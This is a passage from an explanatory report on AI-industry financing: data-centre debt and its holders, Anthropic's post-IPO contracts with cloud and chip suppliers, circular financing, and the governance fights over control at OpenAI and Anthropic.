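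Chip makers can reduce the lenders' worry by guaranteeing what used chips will be worth. They and the big cloud companies also often own shares in the firms that borrow. Some of this is circular financing, in which a supplier funds its own customer. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026) reports the Fed's view that a downturn could hurt these large companies much more than the liabilities on their balance sheets suggest. A fall in AI demand would at once reduce a chip maker's sales, trigger its guarantees and lower the value of its shares in the borrowers.

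### Who holds the debt

Chicago Booth identifies about $520 billion of bonds that the hyperscalers issued themselves. Bondholders can rely on the issuing company's whole business for repayment. If an AI project at Microsoft failed, for example, revenue from Office subscriptions could pay the interest.

According to the Fed, the holders of the separate companies' riskier debt include life insurers, funds that buy high-yield bonds, and business development companies, which lend to firms that are often too small or risky for the bond market. Some of these lenders were already under strain in 2026. 樊 reports that shares in business development companies had fallen, and that funds of this kind were still limiting how much money investors could withdraw.

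The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to big technology firms, data-centre developers, private lenders and electricity companies, among others. Much of this exposure is to very profitable borrowers, and the total is not a forecast of losses. But if a bank has lent to a developer, to the developer's electricity supplier and to a fund holding the developer's debt, all three loans depend on the commercial success of AI.

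The people who end up bearing a loss may not know that they lent to the AI industry. Someone saving for retirement might own part of a fund that lent to the owner of a data centre. Barr worries that this could make a panic worse, because investors who can't tell where the losses are may sell everything connected with AI.

Officials have become more anxious over the year but have not predicted a crisis. In January, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) considered the risks to the financial system moderate in *Financing the AI boom*, written for the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks. But they thought the boom depended on AI firms meeting high expectations for earnings. By July, borrowing by five hyperscalers was comparable to the British government's bond sales, according to a Bank of England comparison in DWealth News' *The AI Investment Story Moves from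 Equity to Debt*.

The Fed's November report still described the banking system as sound and resilient, but it was the first in at least two years with a section on data-centre debt. In a survey for that report, 20 of 23 market contacts named AI as a leading risk to financial stability, up from 10 of 20 in the spring. They worried about share prices and uncertain returns on AI spending, so the answers don't measure fear of debt alone. Fed staff have also begun to model what would happen if AI disappointed.

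### How debt changes the companies' choices

A company with large fixed payments loses more from a delay. Suppose a developer has promised to pay $1 billion a month for computing, and its next model will bring in $1.5 billion a month in revenue. Delaying the model three months for more safety tests would cost the developer $1.5 billion in lost profit if it could cancel the computing for those months, but $4.5 billion if it had to pay for the computing anyway.

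This exaggerates the pressure somewhat. The developer could use the computing power for the tests or for research, and its older models would keep earning money. The pressure should also be weaker at Amazon or Google, which can pay for idle data centres with income from other businesses, than at OpenAI, Anthropic or CoreWeave. Accounts record what a company has to pay and when, but they can't show whether those payments led it to release a model early.

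Lenders also influence which uses of AI look attractive. Revenue that arrives next year can help pay next year's interest, so a developer with heavy commitments has a financial reason to favour a coding assistant that businesses will buy now over scientific research that might pay off in 2035, even if it expects the research to be worth more in the end. But a developer that relies on impatient shareholders has much the same reason.

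Debt can also slow the industry down. Brill argues that credit may set the pace of AI development. Econbrowser similarly argues that rising bond yields hardly affected the cloud companies when they paid from their own cash, but a company that has to borrow may build less when borrowing becomes expensive. An extra percentage point of interest on $1.1 trillion of debt would eventually cost borrowers $11 billion a year. Debt therefore gives a company a reason to release products quickly using the data centres it already has, while lenders may stop it from building more.

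The effect on governments depends on who holds the debt. If an AI company owed money only to a few wealthy investors, officials could let it fail with little concern for the financial system. They would find that harder if its failure damaged pension funds and life insurers just as banks were cutting back on lending. That risk might also make officials more reluctant to adopt a safety rule that delayed new models or left data centres idle, which would add to the industry's structural power.

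Protecting the financial system doesn't require protecting AI companies, though. A central bank can lend to sound banks while a data centre's owners go bankrupt. The lenders could then sell the building to a new owner, who could run it more cheaply because they had paid less for it.

### The dispute over a government backstop

The question became a public argument in November 2025, when OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a *Wall Street Journal* conference that the company was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps government to help finance its chips. She spoke of a government "backstop", meaning a guarantee that would lead lenders to lend more, and at lower rates.

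A guarantee is valuable to the borrower even if the government never pays out. If a guarantee cut the interest rate on $50 billion of debt from 9% to 5%, the borrower would save $2 billion a year. Taxpayers would take on the risk that lenders had charged for, and lenders would have less reason to ask whether the project made sense.

Friar withdrew the remark within hours, saying OpenAI wasn't seeking a backstop for its infrastructure and that her choice of word had confused the point. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout. He argued that America had at least five major frontier developers, so others would take the place of any that failed. Altman said OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, but that it had discussed loan guarantees for building chip factories in the United States.

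The episode is good evidence that a senior executive saw how much a guarantee would help, and that the idea was unpopular enough for OpenAI to disown it immediately. What a government would do in a crisis is harder to infer from it. Sacks's argument works if one developer fails because its models are worse than its rivals', but it doesn't cover a collapse in demand that hits several developers, their landlords and their lenders at the same time.

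Feeley (2026), in *The Next Fannie Mae Is Made of GPUs*, argues that the American government will end up holding the risk of AI debt. Investors expected the government to stand behind Fannie Mae, a mortgage company, and in 2008 it did. AI debt has no comparable history of official support, and officials have said they will not offer any. If investors expected a rescue anyway, they would lend too cheaply, and the resulting build-up of debt would make a rescue more likely.

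### Whether the spending is a bubble

People who call AI a bubble believe that investors are paying for profits that will never arrive. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that investment in American data centres and their equipment will total about $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.6% of the country's economic output each year. That is a larger share than went into the canal, railway, electricity, motorway or telecoms booms.

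As a rough calculation, a 10% return on that $10.3 trillion investment would be about $1 trillion a year. If two-thirds of the money buys equipment that lasts six years, replacing it would cost about another $1.1 trillion a year. The data centres would therefore have to bring in more than $2 trillion a year after paying for electricity and staff. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had combined revenue of $27 billion, or about $108 billion a year. Even if all of that went to the data centres, it would have to grow by about 65% a year for six years to reach that amount. The growth actually needed is lower, because AI also brings in revenue through advertising, office software and other companies' models.

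The counterargument is that revenue and earnings are growing very fast. Sales at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, rose 39% in a year, to an annual rate of $184 billion. 鲍 reports that AWS has $578 billion of unfilled orders, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects growth above 40% in both 2027 and 2028. 樊 notes that, across the stock market, the ratio of share prices to analysts' expected earnings had fallen over the past year because expected earnings had risen, but it was still high by historical standards.

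Amazon's own figures help show what would make the spending worthwhile. In the third quarter, AWS made an operating profit of $17.8 billion, or 39% of its sales. At that rate, it would make $71 billion a year. The table assumes that Amazon invests $440 billion over two years, all of it in AWS. It gives the extra annual profit after two years of growth, with that profit as a percentage of the investment in brackets.

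| Annual growth in AWS sales | AWS keeps 39% of sales as profit | AWS keeps 30% of sales as profit |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | $68 billion (16%) | $37 billion (8%) |
| 25% | $40 billion (9%) | $15 billion (3%) |

If Jassy is right about growth and AWS remains as profitable as it is now, Amazon earns a good return. If growth slows to 25% and the profit margin falls, Amazon would have done better buying government bonds. A lower margin is quite possible even with strong demand, because the cost of the new chips will reduce profits for years after Amazon buys them.

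The $578 billion of orders will become revenue only if the customers honor them. If the total includes Anthropic's promise to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon, nearly a fifth of it depends on one company, which Amazon partly owns.

Rising earnings are also a less independent test than they seem. When a cloud company buys $100 billion of chips it expects to use for five years, the chip maker counts $100 billion of sales immediately, while the buyer subtracts only about $20 billion from its profits in the first year. The two companies' combined earnings therefore look especially good while spending is rising. If the cloud company then stopped buying, the chip maker would lose the sales at once, and the cloud company would still have four years of costs to subtract.

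## Contracts between AI developers and the companies that supply and fund them

Company accounts show how much money passes between AI developers and their suppliers, but not what each side has to do to get it. Those terms are in contracts, which companies usually keep secret. In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, ordered five companies to hand over information about three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic.

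The staff report that followed, the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), draws on documents the companies supplied up to September 2024 and on public sources. To protect trade secrets, the staff often wrote that "at least one" partnership had a certain term without saying which. They did not try to judge whether the deals were legal or had harmed competition.

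### What the cloud companies obtained

According to public figures in the report, Microsoft had put $13.75 billion into OpenAI, while Amazon had put $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion into Anthropic. The cloud companies received shares or rights to profits, and some also received part of the revenue from the developers' models.

Other terms affected how the developers ran their businesses. One contract effectively stopped a developer from releasing a new model on its own service before the model was available on its partner's cloud, so a delay by the partner could hold up the release for everyone else. At least one cloud company was also entitled to advance notice of important decisions.

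The partnerships gave cloud companies detailed information about AI developers they might later compete with. One could see its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends. Another planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs, and one described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model caught up. In 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation".

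The developers also benefited from large discounts on computing, help from the cloud companies' engineers, access to business customers who already used those clouds, and the ability to influence the design of new chips.

In return for investment, AI developers agreed to spend much of the money with the investor. According to public reports, Anthropic committed to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon, before Amazon's latest investment, and $3 billion with Google. One cloud company said publicly that separate teams had negotiated the investment and the spending commitment. But internal documents suggest that several companies saw the two as linked, and one listed a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. Another noted that it could use the machines itself or rent them to someone else if its partner ran out of money.

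The FTC staff worried that a cloud company might keep scarce computing from its partner's rivals. In 2023, one cloud company wrote that it couldn't serve a growing number of startups that needed short bursts of computing. Chips were scarce everywhere at the time, so this isn't strong evidence against the partnerships. The staff also worried that cloud companies could use confidential information to build competing products, and that spending commitments and specialised hardware would make it hard for developers to switch suppliers.

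Lina Khan, the FTC's chair at the time, was less cautious than the staff, saying in the agency's press release that such partnerships "can create lock-in" and deprive startups of what they need. Later events only partly support the worry about lock-in. OpenAI has since ordered huge amounts of computing from Oracle, and Anthropic buys from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom and SpaceX. Neither developer depends on a single supplier any more, though both have made commitments that would be very hard to get out of.

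### Why merger law rarely applied

British and European authorities looked at similar deals and mostly concluded that merger law didn't cover them. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority can review an investment that gives the buyer "material influence" over another company, which can fall well short of control. In September 2024, it decided that Amazon's investment in Anthropic didn't qualify for review because Anthropic's British business was too small and the two companies overlapped too little. Two months later, it found that Google hadn't gained material influence over Anthropic.

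In March 2025, Britain's competition authority concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained control of it, so there was no new merger to review. The European Commission had already decided in 2024 that Microsoft hadn't acquired lasting control of OpenAI.

These decisions leave open whether the partnerships were harmful. Under merger law, authorities assess whether one company has gained influence or control over another, and a supplier can avoid that assessment by taking non-voting shares and putting the terms it cares about in a separate contract. Authorities can still investigate exclusive contracts under other parts of competition law, but usually only after the deal has taken effect.

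### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 made many of its contracts public. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, puts the company's total commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026, slightly more than Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate.

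Some of the promises in the $900 billion are much more binding than others. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports the minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which Anthropic owes even if it doesn't use the capacity. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) gives a slightly higher figure for Microsoft from the final prospectus, the document that describes the shares to buyers. The five largest commitments with published terms are as follows.

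| Supplier | Commitment | How the agreement can end early |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $125.2 billion over five years | Defaults can make much of the remaining rent due at once |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix it |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | Either side gives 90 days' notice, starting in early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion, to April 2036 | Amazon seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix it |
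| Microsoft | At least $47.2 billion, to June 2033 | As with Amazon; Anthropic can also cancel some undelivered capacity |

The SpaceX agreements look like the easiest for Anthropic to leave, but SpaceX can end them just as easily. Zinner reports that spending under them should reach about $3.1 billion a month in December 2026. From spring 2027, SpaceX, which trains competing models, will be able to withdraw a large part of Anthropic's computing at a few months' notice. Losing the rent gives SpaceX a reason not to do this, but a weaker one if it needs the chips for its own models or finds another customer.

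Google and Amazon can't simply walk away, but neither can Anthropic, even if it decides to slow down for safety reasons.

### Money that depends on revenue and chips

Google and Amazon have also promised Anthropic money, on different conditions. Under an agreement from March 2026, Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares and offered up to $20 billion more, which Anthropic could request until the end of 2030. Google can delay the funding tied to revenue targets if Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months falls short of them. Amazon bought $5 billion of shares in April and offered up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as the computing capacity in their commercial agreements reaches certain milestones.

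Google's condition could discourage Anthropic from delaying a model for more safety testing. Suppose, with invented figures, that the target is $80 billion and Anthropic expects to earn $82 billion. A delay that cost $4 billion in revenue would put Anthropic below the target, so Google could hold back money just as Anthropic's income was falling. Amazon's condition wouldn't penalise the same delay as long as the data centres opened on time, but it does give Anthropic a reason to expand quickly.

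Google's condition probably has little effect for now. Anthropic says it has historically exceeded the targets, and it has plenty of other money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put its funds at $131 billion in October, and Anthropic kept about $117 billion from the listing and the accompanying share sale. Only $10 billion of Google's offer remains. The condition would matter more in a slump, when Anthropic might miss its targets and other investors might also refuse to fund it.

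### Amazon's notes

Amazon's largest gain comes from older convertible notes, which are loans the lender can turn into shares instead of taking repayment. Amazon lent $6.2 billion interest-free, and the notes convert into 1.84 billion shares at about $3.37 each. At the listing price of $83, those shares were worth about $152.8 billion, nearly 25 times the loan.

Some of the notes have not yet become shares because Amazon's agreement limits its stake to 12%. Notes converted into about 293 million shares at the listing, and the rest can convert at the end of each quarter if there is room under the limit. After the listing conversion, Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic's outstanding shares, so the limit is presumably based on a broader share count. Without the limit, Amazon would have held 23.6%. Amazon can waive the limit but has chosen not to.

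Until the notes convert to shares, they give Amazon an owner's possible gain and some of a lender's protection. Each $1 rise in Anthropic's share price adds $1.84 billion to the value of Amazon's original claim. If any notes are still outstanding when the loan ends, Anthropic must repay them. Amazon can also recover the money by deducting it from certain payments it owes Anthropic, which would help Amazon if Anthropic were short of cash.

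The notes also distort Anthropic's accounts. When Anthropic's shares rise in value, so does its debt to Amazon, and it has to record the increase as a loss. Mowshowitz explains that this caused an $80 billion accounting loss in the first half of 2026, even though the business brought in more cash than it spent in that period.

### Rent that becomes debt

Broadcom's contract with Anthropic links supply and lending more closely. Anthropic is leasing Google-designed TPU chips from Broadcom for about $125.2 billion over five years. It can pay up to $42 billion of that, about a third, by giving Broadcom notes instead of cash. Rijo reports that Anthropic can't use these notes to raise cash for anything else.

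The interest rate rises from 9% to 13% on notes that Anthropic issues during what the contract calls a breach period. Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter. If Anthropic left $1 billion of rent unpaid this way for five years, it would owe about $1.56 billion at 9% and $1.90 billion at 13%. The arrangement lets Anthropic get chips before it has the revenue to pay for them, but the debt becomes expensive if that revenue never comes.

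KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips* describes other protections for Broadcom. Anthropic put cash in a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit and may have to add more. Certain defaults could make a large part of the rent due immediately while limiting Anthropic's use of the $42 billion to pay it. Anthropic might therefore have less access to the credit when it most needs it. Anthropic warned investors that Broadcom's role as both lender and chip supplier creates "potential conflicts of interest" that could affect its access to computing.

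Broadcom depends on the arrangement too. trend.at's *Broadcom leiht Anthropic Milliarden für Chip-Anmietung* (2026) reports that Anthropic should provide about a third of Broadcom's AI revenue in 2027, or around $38 billion of the roughly $115 billion Broadcom forecasts. Broadcom can make demands of Anthropic, but it would badly hurt itself by cutting Anthropic off.

Other investors have taken on part of the financing. In June, Broadcom (2026) announced a $35 billion financing for Anthropic's computing, led by the investment firm Apollo in partnership with Blackstone.

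### Suppliers as shareholders

When Anthropic went public, seven of the companies that supply it with chips or computing bought $26 billion of its shares in a separate private sale.

| Buyer | Amount | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $10 billion | Chips and cloud computing |
| Nvidia | $10 billion | Chips |
| AMD | $2.5 billion | Chips |
| Broadcom | $1 billion | Leased chips |
| Microsoft | $1 billion | Cloud computing |
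| Micron | $1 billion | Memory for AI chips |
| TSMC Partners | $0.5 billion | Chip manufacturing, through its parent TSMC |

The suppliers had already promised much of the money for these purchases, so the purchases are less of a sudden show of confidence than they look. Google's $10 billion reduced the financing it still had to offer by the same amount. AMD's $2.5 billion counts towards an earlier agreement to buy up to $5 billion of shares as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips. Nvidia had reported an agreement in late 2025 to invest up to $10 billion. Cape Fear Advisors connects that agreement with Nvidia's purchase, although Nvidia hasn't confirmed the link. If the two are linked, only $3.5 billion of the $26 billion was new.

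The $26 billion bought 2.37% of the company, and all seven buyers received non-voting Class N shares. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that these shares generally become voting shares if the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer. An unrelated buyer of Google's Class N shares could therefore vote them, even though Google can't.

### Influence without votes

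A contract can give a supplier more useful power than voting shares. Even if Google's 13.4% stake in Anthropic carried votes, Google couldn't outvote the founders, who have a majority on general matters. But if Anthropic misses a target, Google can delay the funding tied to it without persuading other shareholders. Broadcom holds only a tiny part of the company, yet under the terms of its lease, a serious default could leave Anthropic owing tens of billions of dollars at once.

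Contractual rights are narrower than votes, however. Google can delay money when Anthropic misses its revenue target, but it can't use that condition to choose Anthropic's next chief executive or order the company to release a model. A supplier may have the most influence when a contract is due for renewal or a developer asks for extra chips, because the supplier can then ask for something new in return.

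The pressure created by the existing terms is hard to judge because Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets in Google's agreement, the amounts of capacity in Amazon's and the price of each group of chips. Without the targets, outsiders can't tell how far Anthropic is exceeding them. US rules allow a company to redact confidential information that it considers immaterial to investors.

Suppliers' filings fill in few of the gaps in AI developers' disclosures. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's amended prospectus with its partners' 2026 filings and found 18 business relationships. Both sides named each other in only four of them. Akamai disclosed a commitment of about $11.6 billion from Anthropic, but Anthropic's prospectus didn't attribute that commitment to Akamai by name.

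Zinner also points out that a supplier may have a right without having used it to pressure Anthropic. Better evidence of pressure would be an email in which Google threatened to withhold money, or board minutes showing that Anthropic moved a release date to meet a target. Without such records, the contracts only show where pressure could arise. But even without a threat, a company might bring a release forward because it knew a target was close.

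### OpenAI's suppliers and investors

OpenAI hasn't published its contracts in the same way, so its obligations are harder to assess. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) counts $730.4 billion in computing contracts for OpenAI and $671.5 billion for Anthropic. It classes $441.7 billion of Anthropic's total as non-cancelable. Most of OpenAI's contracts have no published cancellation terms, so it's unclear whether OpenAI could leave its contracts more easily than Anthropic could.

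OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft has become less exclusive. Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud provider when the FTC began its study. Under terms the companies announced in October 2025, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing business, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft kept about 27% of OpenAI and the right to use OpenAI's models and products until 2032.

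Oracle has about $300 billion of computing contracts with OpenAI through Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme. AIStockWire counts OpenAI as the only customer behind Oracle's total. Oracle has to build much of this capacity before OpenAI pays for it, so problems at OpenAI could quickly hurt Oracle.

Nvidia announced in September 2025 that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed Nvidia's chips. Nvidia has since taken a stake, and trend.at reported in October 2026 that the two companies were discussing a $250 billion guarantee from Nvidia. With a guarantee that large, lenders and landlords might judge a deal with OpenAI mostly by Nvidia's finances.

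In AMD's deal with OpenAI, the developer can acquire shares in its supplier. In October 2025, AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each as OpenAI installs AMD's chips and AMD's share price reaches certain levels. At $600, the highest of those levels, all 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion. The deal works like a discount on the chips, but it leaves AMD's other shareholders owning a smaller part of the company.

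SoftBank, a Japanese investment company that is mainly a funder, agreed in March 2025 to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI. The amount could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't reorganise its for-profit business by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the reorganisation in October. This deal is stronger evidence of investor influence than Anthropic's blacked-out targets, because both the condition and OpenAI's later decision are public. But OpenAI had announced that it wanted to reorganise before SoftBank set the deadline, so the money may have affected the timing more than the decision.

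### How circular financing works

Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, and the developer spends $8 billion of it on the chip maker's chips. The chips cost $3 billion to make.

The chip maker reports $8 billion of sales and a $5 billion profit on them. It has paid out $13 billion in cash and received $8 billion, which leaves it with $5 billion less cash and a stake in the developer. It gains overall only if that stake turns out to be worth more than $5 billion.

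| | Outside demand arrives | Outside demand doesn't arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Final value of the $10 billion stake | $15 billion | $0 |
| Profit on the chips | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Gain or loss on the stake | $5 billion | −$10 billion |
| Overall result | $10 billion | −$5 billion |

If people want the developer's models, it can buy its next chips with money from its own customers. The chip maker has then helped a good customer get started and profited from both the chip sales and its stake. If people don't want the models, the developer can't buy more chips unless the chip maker invests again. Without that investment, the chip maker's sales to the developer stop and it has to write off its stake.

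Even in the bad case, the chip maker loses only half of what it invested, because it made a profit on the chips. FTC staff suggested, for similar reasons, that cloud companies might use circular spending to limit their losses. Other investors can lose more, because they might see the $8 billion of sales, conclude that AI demand is booming, and lend another $20 billion for data centres that nobody needs.

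It matters how much of a developer's spending its suppliers fund. According to the FTC's figures, Google had invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic, which had promised to spend at least $3 billion with Google. Google's investment could have paid for up to 85% of that minimum.

The proportion is much lower now. Google's 2026 investments and its remaining offer to invest total $30 billion, about a quarter of the $121.3 billion minimum that Anthropic owes it. Amazon's 2026 investment and offer total $20 billion, or 18% of the $110 billion that Anthropic owes it. Anthropic also had about $17 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Some of that came from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which supply Anthropic and also buy its models, but much of what they buy goes into products for their own customers.

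Anthropic's growth is therefore more than its suppliers' money returning to them, but most of the $900 billion still has to come from future customers or new investors.

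## Company charters and the struggles over control at OpenAI and Anthropic

A developer's board of directors can replace its chief executive, and the company's charter determines who chooses the board. OpenAI and Anthropic both adopted structures meant to let someone put a public mission ahead of investors' returns. So far, only OpenAI has had an open fight over control.

### OpenAI's capped-profit company

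OpenAI's nonprofit could accept donations but couldn't sell shares, because a charity has no owners. In March 2019 it set up a company that could take investment while the nonprofit's board stayed in control. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, or $1 billion on a $10 million investment, and anything above that cap would go to the nonprofit.

Investors and employees had to agree in writing that OpenAI's mission, AI that benefits all of humanity, came before their returns. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a stake in the company, and those who did couldn't vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI warned investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

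Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board. Its licence to OpenAI's technology excluded artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The nonprofit's board decided when OpenAI had built such a system, so on paper it could deny Microsoft access to OpenAI's most valuable product.

These terms gave investors few legal rights, but OpenAI still needed their money to build each new model. If the board had used its powers in a way investors strongly opposed, the company might have had trouble paying for the next one.

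### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six directors made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They didn't need any investor's consent, and Microsoft found out only shortly before the public did.

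The board never explained the dismissal in any detail. Investors pressed for Altman's return, and within three days Microsoft had offered him a new research laboratory of his own. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, then signed a letter threatening to follow him. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) attributes the reversal to the staff revolt and "huge pressure from investors".

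The employees' threat worked because Microsoft made it easy to carry out. Microsoft had the computing power, the money and a licence to OpenAI's existing models. The employees could have continued much of their work there, leaving the board with legal control of a company with hardly any staff.

Employees also had money at stake. Many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and would probably have fallen through if the company collapsed. An employee with $2 million of shares and no explanation from the board had a financial reason to sign. So the number of signatures doesn't measure how much of the revolt was loyalty to Altman.

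The episode is a poor test of whether a board can stop a dangerous model. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about AI safety. A board that could point to a specific danger might have kept the support of more staff. Delaying a model by three months is also a much smaller step than removing a popular chief executive, and fewer people would resign over it.

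### Funding that depended on a new structure

In October 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors who could reportedly ask for their money back if the company didn't convert to a more conventional structure within two years. In December, it proposed having a public benefit corporation run the business. The nonprofit would get shares and do charitable work in fields such as health and education, but would lose control of the company. SoftBank's investment in March 2025 added an earlier deadline for the conversion, the end of that year.

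OpenAI couldn't make the change without satisfying the attorneys general of Delaware, where it was incorporated, and California, where it had its headquarters. The law reserves a charity's assets for its charitable purpose, and state attorneys general can go to court to protect them. Both officials examined the plan, and former employees and charities urged them to intervene. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, was also suing the company. In May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. It completed the conversion on 28 October.

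| | Company created in 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Result of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors' returns | Capped | Uncapped | Uncapped |
| Who controls the board | Nonprofit | Not the nonprofit | Nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation |
| Weight of the mission | Comes before profit | Directors balance it against profit | Directors balance it against profit, except on safety and security, where only the mission counts |

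Whether removing the cap helped or hurt the nonprofit depends on how much OpenAI eventually pays out. Suppose the caps gave investors the first $1 trillion that OpenAI ever paid out and the nonprofit the rest. If OpenAI paid out $500 billion in total, the nonprofit would get nothing under the caps but $130 billion with a 26% stake. If it paid out $5 trillion, the nonprofit would get $4 trillion under the caps but only $1.3 trillion with the stake. In this example, the caps are better for the nonprofit if total payouts exceed about $1.35 trillion. The nonprofit also received a right to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, which would restore some of what it lost in the case of very large payouts.

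The foundation therefore gave up part of what it would have received if OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable, in exchange for a large share of the gains if OpenAI does only moderately well. This also changed its incentives, because under the caps moderate profits went to investors, whereas now the foundation gains whenever OpenAI's shares rise.

### What the foundation can do now

At the conversion, the foundation held about 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. OpenAI has raised more money since, so the percentages have probably changed, but the foundation's control doesn't depend on them. Stokel-Walker reports that a memorandum with California's attorney general confirms the foundation's authority to appoint and remove every director of the company.

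The same memorandum covers the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the foundation's board. The committee can order changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's safety thresholds. Delaware required the committee's chair to sit on the foundation's board but not the company's. OpenAI must also notify Delaware's attorney general before making significant changes to its governance.

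Before a release, an internal Safety Advisory Group normally assesses the model's risks and recommends safeguards. Altman or a designee then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee can overrule that decision, but to do so it must learn about a problem in time and be willing to act against the chief executive's judgement.

Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so the foundation largely supervises itself. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar specialising in nonprofits, told Stokel-Walker that with so much overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She still thinks the settlement is stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mostly giving out grants. Two foundation directors have more distance from the business. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, does not sit on the company's board, and Paul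 Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation in September 2026, attends that board without a vote.

### Whether investors, staff or regulators decided the outcome

One reading of this history, that investors prevailed over the nonprofit, fits the events of 2024 and 2025 well. Investors wanted ordinary shares, made some of their funding conditional on a new structure, and got uncapped returns. The board also lost much of its power over Microsoft, because Microsoft's licence now covers models developed after OpenAI declares that it has reached artificial general intelligence, and the October 2025 terms require an independent panel to verify any such declaration.

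OpenAI's foundation kept the right to appoint the whole board, which it would probably have lost if investors had simply won. The December 2024 plan would have ended that right, but OpenAI abandoned that part of the plan after talking to the attorneys general. This is good evidence that the attorneys general influenced the decision, though Musk's lawsuit and public criticism may have contributed too.

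OpenAI's employees probably did defeat the nonprofit in November 2023, when the board gave way after nearly all of them threatened to leave. But they weren't acting independently of capital. Their threat relied on Microsoft's offer of jobs, and their shares were valuable because investors wanted to buy them. Without that offer, some would surely still have signed, since AI researchers could easily find work elsewhere, but keeping the team together would have been much harder.

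Investors seem to have prevailed on returns, while regulators preserved the nonprofit's formal control. It is less certain how much power that control provides in practice. The attorneys general protected the foundation's right to dismiss directors, but their conditions don't stop employees from leaving for a rival if the foundation uses that right. The committee's power to halt a release could be more useful, because it lets the foundation intervene without starting a fight over who runs the company.

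The confrontation at OpenAI shows that the legal power to dismiss the chief executive does not always protect a mission-bound board from its funders. It can't show how often such boards lose, because the public mostly hears about disputes that become open conflicts. Outsiders might never know if a board quietly persuaded a chief executive to delay a model, or dropped an objection because a funding round was about to close. OpenAI's board also weakened its own position by not explaining the dismissal, so a better-prepared board might do better with the same charter.

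### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic and approached the same problem by changing who elects the directors, rather than putting a charity in charge as OpenAI had. In its 2023 description of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, Anthropic explained that normally only shareholders can elect, remove and sue directors. A public benefit corporation's directors may consider the public's interests, but the public cannot hold them to it. Anthropic therefore created a special class of shares for a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company.

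The trust's power grew in stages, and since February 2026 it has had the right to elect four of Anthropic's seven directors. It may not have full control over all four choices, since Zinner notes that one seat needs an additional approval. Before the listing, Reed Hastings (a founder of Netflix), Chris Liddell (a former White House official and finance executive) and Vas Narasimhan (who runs the drug company Novartis) held three of the trust's seats, and the fourth was vacant.

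Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023. Trustees now choose their own successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

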